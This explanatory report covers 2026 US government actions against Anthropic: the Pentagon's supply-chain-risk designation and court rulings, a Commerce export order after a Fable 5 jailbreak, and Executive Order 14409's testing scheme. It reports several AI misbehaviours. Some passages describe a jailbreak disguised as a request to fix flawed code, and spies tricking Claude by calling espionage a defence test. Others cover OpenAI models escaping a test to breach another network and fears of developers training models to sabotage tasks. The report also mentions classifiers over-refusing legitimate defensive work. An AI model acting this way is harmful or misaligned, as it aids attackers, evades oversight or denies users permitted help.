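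A designation under § 3252 keeps a company out of sensitive military systems, whether it sells to the department directly or through another contractor. Under such a designation, an arms maker could not build Claude into a missile's control software but could still use it to run its payroll. Hegseth's announcement banned the payroll use too, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude on a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

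### The government's case

The government's central argument is that voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and the law limits what those forces may do, so a company that adds its own limits puts its executives above both. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. An officer under attack by a swarm of drones could not wait for an answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company did not object to it.

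Michael added a technical argument in a four-page memo of 2 March. He called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, the government's lawyers argued instead that a developer could secretly train the next Claude to fail at tasks the developer disapproved of, and that tests might not reveal this.

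*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) is a statement from an advocacy institute that supported the government in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor that missions depend on creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

### The company's case

Amodei said in his public statement that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, given the harm a mistake would cause. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

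If he was right about the law, a promise to stay within it protects people less than it appears to. The same is true of autonomous weapons. Apart from the general laws of war, the main American limit on them is a Defense Department directive, which the department can rewrite. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore lets the department set part of its own limit.

Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking out. The Pentagon could have bought AI elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Officials' behaviour was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos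 model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use.

### What the judges decided

| Date in 2026 | Court | Measure | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California trial court | Both announcements and the § 3252 designation | Suspended |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Designation under the 2018 act | Left in force while the case continued |
| 27 August | California trial court | Both announcements and the § 3252 designation | Unlawful |
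| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Designation under the 2018 act | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted nearly all of Anthropic's case. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, citing the announcements' attacks on the company's "arrogance" and ideology. She also found that it had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She read § 3252 as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government had also broken its own procedure, because the letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

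Lin only partly answered the government's argument about democratic control. She agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but held that this freedom does not let it punish a critic. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she did not rule on whether Claude was fit to control weapons.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an armed conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that in September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that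 the department considered authorised and necessary.

Anthropic's technical evidence had not reassured Katsas at the hearing in May. Whatever was true of the current model, he said, AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". On retaliation, the majority concluded that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had seen no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

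The two courts applied different statutes and also seem to have asked different questions. Lin asked whether officials really believed their stated reason, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether a sensible official could have believed it. A government will usually pass the second test, since any developer could in theory tamper with its next model. The weakness of the majority's reasoning is that it could apply to any developer. Government lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so only the government's distrust of Anthropic sets it apart.

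Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

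At the start of December, Anthropic had won against one designation and lost against the other. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but Lin ruled against the wider boycott.

### Was this military capture?

The strongest evidence of capture is that Michael was negotiating to remove Anthropic's limits when he wrote the assessment calling the company a threat for keeping them. The department's rules assigned such assessments to an intelligence official, who would have had less at stake in the contract. Michael said a reorganisation had moved AI assessments to his office, but the department had not changed the rule.

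The public learned much more about this decision than it usually does about security decisions, but only because Anthropic sued. Even Anthropic had not seen the factual basis for the designation until the government filed its whole record publicly in court. The record contained no secret intelligence about the company, and vetting before the dispute had raised no supply chain concern.

Congress had made no public safety rule for the Pentagon to take over. Anthropic's limits were private contract terms, which a customer may reasonably reject. The department went further and tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. Other developers now know that a similar refusal might bring the same response, and 38 people who work in AI told the California court that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range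 of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could count as a supply chain risk.

### The argument about risk thresholds

Military influence could also weaken AI safety without any open dispute. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that the rush to adopt AI for defence lowers accepted safety standards, and that these lower standards can spread to civilian systems.

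Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, thought technologists should estimate how likely a machine is to kill people and society should decide how much of that risk to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

Governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap, using a supposed race with China to justify fast adoption. These groups borrow terms such as "safety case" but leave out the numbers. In established industries, a safety case shows that a system meets a preset threshold. For example, a protective device at the third of four standard levels may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. A promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe"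 includes no comparable threshold for an inspector to check.

They argue that general tests of a model's abilities don't solve this problem, because safety depends on the task. A model that scores well on puzzles may still misidentify a target. They also expect lower standards to harm the armed forces, since commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

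The Anthropic dispute only partly fits this account, because the developer wanted the stricter limit and the military wanted to remove it. Under Starr's division of labour, a company would not decide how much risk the public should bear, which gives the government some support. But a defence secretary would not decide it through contract policy either. In Lin's account of the negotiations, neither side proposed a failure rate at which an autonomous weapon would become acceptable.

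### How MIL-STD-882 sets acceptable risk

The Pentagon already has a method for making such decisions. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, dates from 1969. Under the 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, engineers list every hazard and rate its severity, from negligible to catastrophic, which includes any death, and its probability, from frequent to improbable. A matrix combines the two ratings.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
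|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a fault in a robotic vehicle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a soldier over the vehicle's life. That chance is "remote" on the standard's suggested scale, which uses the term for odds between one in a million and one in a thousand, so the risk is serious. Engineers should first try to design the fault out, then add safety devices, and rely on warnings and training last. If they reduce the chance to below one in a million, the risk becomes medium.

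The matrix rating determines who must accept the remaining risk: the programme manager for a low or medium risk, a more senior executive for a serious one, and the service's top procurement official for a high one. No rating forbids anything. The standard is therefore less of a fixed threshold than Khlaaf and Myers West's argument suggests, but it does make a named official responsible for the risk.

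The standard treats software differently because its failure rate is hard to estimate. The checks required depend on how much control the software has and how bad a failure could be. Software that controls a potentially lethal system without human intervention needs the most rigorous checks, including analysis of its design and code. Engineers cannot analyse the billions of numbers in a language model that way, which supports Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons. The standard has little to offer on his other concern, mass surveillance, because it covers accidents rather than intended harm.

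### Do lower standards spread?

Military safety methods have reached civilian industry. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis for the Minuteman nuclear missile. The method traces an accident back through the failures that could cause it, and aircraft makers and nuclear regulators later adopted it. In this case, though, the method that spread was a demanding one, and it made civilian technology safer.

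There is much less evidence that *lower* military standards spread. Khlaaf and Myers West say that military standards can set precedents for civilian ones and that the reverse also happens, which is a reason to watch for the effect with AI but not proof of it. It is hard to find a clear case of a civilian regulator relaxing an AI limit because the armed forces had done so. Shared models and tests may matter more than copying. If hospitals and armies buy the same model and rely on the same general tests, the weaknesses of those tests affect both.

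The Anthropic case shows how fast a defence decision can spread through a government. Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the housing finance regulator and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stopped using Claude or refused to approve it, though none had found a fault in it. However, the president's order spread a ban on a supplier rather than a lower safety standard.

Defence standards have sometimes been stricter than civilian ones. In 1968 the Pentagon required that a nuclear weapon have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating by accident in normal conditions over its lifetime. In the 1990s Britain's Ministry of Defence required developers to prove mathematically that safety-critical software met its specification, while the main civil aviation standard treated such proofs as optional. The ministry later dropped the requirement.

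Armed forces have more reason to be strict about accidents that would kill their own people or wreck their own equipment than about harm to outsiders, such as the people who lived downwind of the Nevada bomb tests. The same difference separates Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An unreliable autonomous weapon could harm the troops who use it, so the Pentagon has its own motive to test one carefully. Mass surveillance would harm Americans who have no part in the contract, even if Claude worked perfectly.

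## The June 2026 export order against two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department ordered the company not to let foreigners use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The United States had never before used export law to restrict access to an AI model. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, but did not publish the standard it had applied.

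### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, but because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, it went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use such models to repair their own software. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

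Officials changed their minds within three days. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. The jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

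The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and who refused to cooperate. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something that worked like a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's statement of 12 June called the flaws minor and already known, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

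Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It required Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before providing either model to foreign nationals anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

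Negotiations began almost at once. On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and on Monday Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). His letter also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but left Fable 5 restricted (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Officials therefore restored access to the more dangerous model first, which makes sense if they cared mainly about who was using it.

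Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June. According to a New York Times report by Frenkel and Swanson, Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for these and later models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
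|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | The same organisations, with more to follow |

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's main change was a new classifier, a small AI system that watches a conversation and blocks requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had got no further than this safety margin.

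The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure covers only Amazon's technique, and Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

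Anthropic also tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were ordinary, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak technique, because easy examples don't show what Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same technique on a harder target. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart, but it had a strong interest in resuming sales, and the government kept its own evidence private.

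Neither side had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily other people could find the technique.

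If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. It might score high on the last, since thousands of programmers ask models to fix flawed code every day. Officials who worried most about how easily criminals could repeat the jailbreak could have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

The new classifier wrongly blocks more routine coding requests than before, and some users complained of worse performance within days of Fable 5's return, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Overcautious models can also hinder people defending against cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. The breached company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests, as five U.S. senators complained in an August 2026 letter.

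### The letter and the powers it cited

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly often for chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A typical letter requires an exporter to get a licence before supplying a particular Chinese customer that may be involved in weapons programmes. The department doesn't publish these letters, but public rules often follow. The Anthropic letter named no suspect customer and applied to every foreigner.

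The letter cited two powers. One was Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Under this section, the government first identifies such a technology through a process that includes public comment. Commerce then controls its export, if necessary through interim measures "such as by informing a person that a license is required". This second step allows a letter like Lutnick's, but only after the government has identified the technology. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

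The other power was section 744.22 of the department's export regulations. It lets officials require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

That worry had some basis. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, and that the spies had tricked it by presenting the operation as a test of defences. The Amazon jailbreak also disguised a request as defensive work, so officials had reason to take it seriously even if the flaws found with it were trivial.

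The risk of Chinese or Russian spying still doesn't explain a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, accepts that the public record supports the fear of foreign spies but calls the ban's reach unprecedented. The government could defend that reach by pointing out that a spy can open an account as easily from London as from Beijing, but a spy can also open one through an American front company, which the order would not have stopped if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

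Export law suited the problem poorly because an export order applies only to foreigners, while a faulty safeguard is just as dangerous when an American criminal exploits it. The order stopped everyone from using the jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

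The order's effect inside the United States depended on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But a foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it reveals nothing. The essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

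One of the department's three possible replies is that it was controlling the model's weights, which are the clearest case of technology. Rozenshtein objects that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

The government could argue instead that dangerous answers are technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this argument could apply to some answers. However, the letter named the two models, not any kind of answer, and a ban on every use blocks harmless requests too, such as asking for a cooking recipe.

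The most interesting reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of this. If enough answers let a rival copy much of what a model can do, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs. This is a fair reading of the current rules, though distilling a frontier model may do more harm than copying a program.

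Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he was right, Anthropic could have left both models running. But a company that has ninety minutes to decide and could face criminal penalties is unlikely to rely on that interpretation.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the question by letting the department control remote access to items that already fall under export law. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. Meanwhile, the department has continued to treat remote services as within its authority, most recently with the November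 2026 licence requirement for rented computing power.

### The abandoned rule on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration added the weights of advanced AI models to the export control list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which also capped chip exports by country. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". When officials wanted to restrict a model thirteen months later, the list had no entry they could use.

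| | 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Published regulation | Private letter to one company |
| What it controlled | Weights | Any provision of the model to a foreigner |
| Could a foreigner still use the model remotely? | Yes | No |
| Could other developers tell whether it covered them? | Yes | No |
| What happened to it | Dropped without enforcement | Withdrawn after 18 days |

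The older rule would not have solved the problem that worried officials in June, because a jailbreak doesn't require the weights. But every developer could tell from it whether they were covered. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features concern them, they could publish a control in a temporary category that the regulations reserve for items not yet on the main list. This would be nearly as fast as a letter and would apply to all developers.

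### A customer goes to court

Anthropic called the order disproportionate but chose to negotiate. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, challenged the order in court. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

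Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of the ordinary rules on public comment and court review, so Legion couldn't rely on the usual arguments against a federal agency. It argued instead that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and that Fable 5's answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic emergencies protects from government bans.

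The complaint is the latest reported step in the case. A week after Legion filed it, Lutnick withdrew the order it had asked the judge to set aside, so the case may well end without a ruling. Legion could reply that the dispute is unresolved because Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider. Until a court decides, the department can issue another such order on the same doubtful authority.

The order's short duration thus protected it from review. In the supply chain dispute, the California court took about four weeks to suspend the Pentagon's measures, even though it was acting urgently. An order that lasts 18 days can end before a judge rules, and by then customers have lost access and the company has made concessions.

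Congress could question the order but could not stop it. The House letter of 18 June contained twelve questions, including whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. In August the five senators were still asking how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company could appeal. They wanted Congress to write a public framework into law.

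### Did the government need to act this way?

The best argument for the order is that officials acted within days of hearing about a possible danger, using a law already in force. They had reason to expect a dangerous model, because Anthropic had said publicly that it had built one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault, officials also had few gentler options left.

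Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to stop a release. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. After the shutdown, the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The earlier proposal suggests that this request was not only a reaction to losing its best product.

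The government had published no standard, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to the jailbreak or acting out of hostility toward Anthropic. Some evidence suggests a grudge. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. But on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company, though they treated OpenAI far more gently.

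The order brought some safety benefits. Fable 5 has a better classifier for one technique, and Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its testers and computing power for its research. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this would probably have happened anyway. Officials could have acted about as fast under a published rule that let them suspend a model for a few days but required them to show the developer their evidence and justify any extension. OpenAI and Google would also have learned from such a rule what to fix in their own models. President Trump had created a voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409, ten days before the letter, but it gave officials no power to suspend a model.

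### What the order cost among allies

Allies lost access too. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend after the shutdown seeking an exemption, and Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the few bodies able to judge independently whether the jailbreak mattered, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and was still evaluating the models when it lost access.

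The European Union negotiated with Anthropic for weeks over access to Mythos, got an offer in early June and lost it within days. Lutnick approved the first group of partners on 26 June, and all of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency was among the bodies left without access, and Brussels had to open talks with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports.

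In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the order to the Snowden affair, which he dealt with as acting commerce secretary in 2013. After Edward Snowden revealed how American spies collected data from internet companies, President Obama assured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens. Foreigners concluded that it did apply to them and began to look for other suppliers. Obama later declassified many documents and added safeguards, but the distrust lasted for years. An order that bars only foreigners sends them the same message, and Kerry thinks it pushes allies to treat the United States as an adversary in return.

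A firm with staff in several countries may have Fable 5 built into its sales software or coding tools, where nobody checks users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for such companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises them to identify every system that might use a restricted model and to prepare a substitute.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue more generally that if defenders come to depend on frontier models to find flaws before attackers do, a country's defences are weaker if another government can cut off its access "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances". Such a country will want models that nobody can take away, but few countries can build their own, because the cost of training the leading models grows two to three and a half times each year and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing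 power. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of access guaranteed by treaty or contract, shared regional projects, and open-weight models that a country runs on its own machines. They concede that the danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

There is some evidence that customers are moving this way, but not much that the order caused it. Kerry counts 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries to build national AI capacity, but many of them must have begun before June. The senators point out that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese developer roughly doubled after the shutdown, but that reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior. European governments joined an American-led agreement on AI supply chains later that month. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026),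 a European Commission spokesman said the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, another American model, while it waited for Mythos.

Repeated interruptions would make that choice harder to defend. In September the White House again kept new American models from British testers, this time for 17 days. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Chinese open-weight models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. Commerce cannot switch off a copy that a customer has already downloaded, or require a safeguard on it. A foreign hospital that replaced Fable 5 with such a model could not be cut off by another letter, but it would lose the classifier that resulted from the June letter.

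## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's export order against two Claude models. The executive order created a voluntary scheme under which developers let the government examine their most capable models before release. The text of the order is public, but the tests are classified, and the White House has refused to publish the framework that explains how the scheme works.

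### What the order set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
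2. Officials test the model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the defence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether the model passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", which it has chosen together with the government. Early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems.

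In the text, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a delay before public release. The text doesn't limit how long the partners may have a model to themselves.

The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It names no statute as its legal basis, whereas the reporting duty Biden imposed relied on the Defense Production Act. A president needs no special power to invite companies to cooperate, and this helped officials work quickly. The framework is dated 31 July, 59 days after Trump signed the order.

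The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were in charge of the design. They had to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the civilian testing centre CAISI. But the NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST when deciding which models are covered.

In early May the White House was discussing a larger role for the military, in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On 21 May it withdrew a draft of the order that, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), would have required a 90-day review. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, credits David Sacks with getting the period shortened, but considers this a minor concession because the government still sees every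 important model first.

### What is classified and what is withheld

The order classifies the tests. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". But the order does not classify the framework, which covers how a developer submits a model, how officials must protect the model and who gets early access, so outside observers expected to read the framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents. An official told Axios that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

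Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued four agencies on 1 September, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of those records.

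| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, and the privilege for internal advice |
| A draft of the order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | The privilege for internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and business confidentiality |

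The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. Either they classified the framework at some point, or the official who spoke in August gave the wrong impression. The privilege for internal advice also looks like a weak reason to withhold a finished policy, because it mainly protects drafts and discussion. No court was known to have ruled on these claims by early November.

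The earliest message on the list that names partners is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were already approving partners while still writing the rules for choosing them. The only record on the list about the scheme's legal authority is a draft withheld from the public, so outsiders cannot check what power officials think they are using.

As of early December, the White House does not appear to have published any part of the framework or the threshold.

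### Are open-weight models excluded?

Some accounts say the scheme leaves out open-weight models, but the order does not mention them. The claim comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on people briefed on White House meetings on 4 August. They said the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It also reportedly says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. A day later, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials might extend the scheme to open models. The report of an exclusion is credible, but the framework is unpublished and may have changed since.

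If the report is accurate, the scheme omits open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw, even though the best of them are only months behind closed models on cyber tasks.

A voluntary American review cannot compel a Chinese developer to take part, which gives officials a practical reason to leave out Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models like Kimi K3. But this does not explain why the framework also leaves out American open-weight models, which the government could examine before their developers publish the weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests another motive, which is that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed developers more than it fears Chinese competition.

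### Who has read the rules

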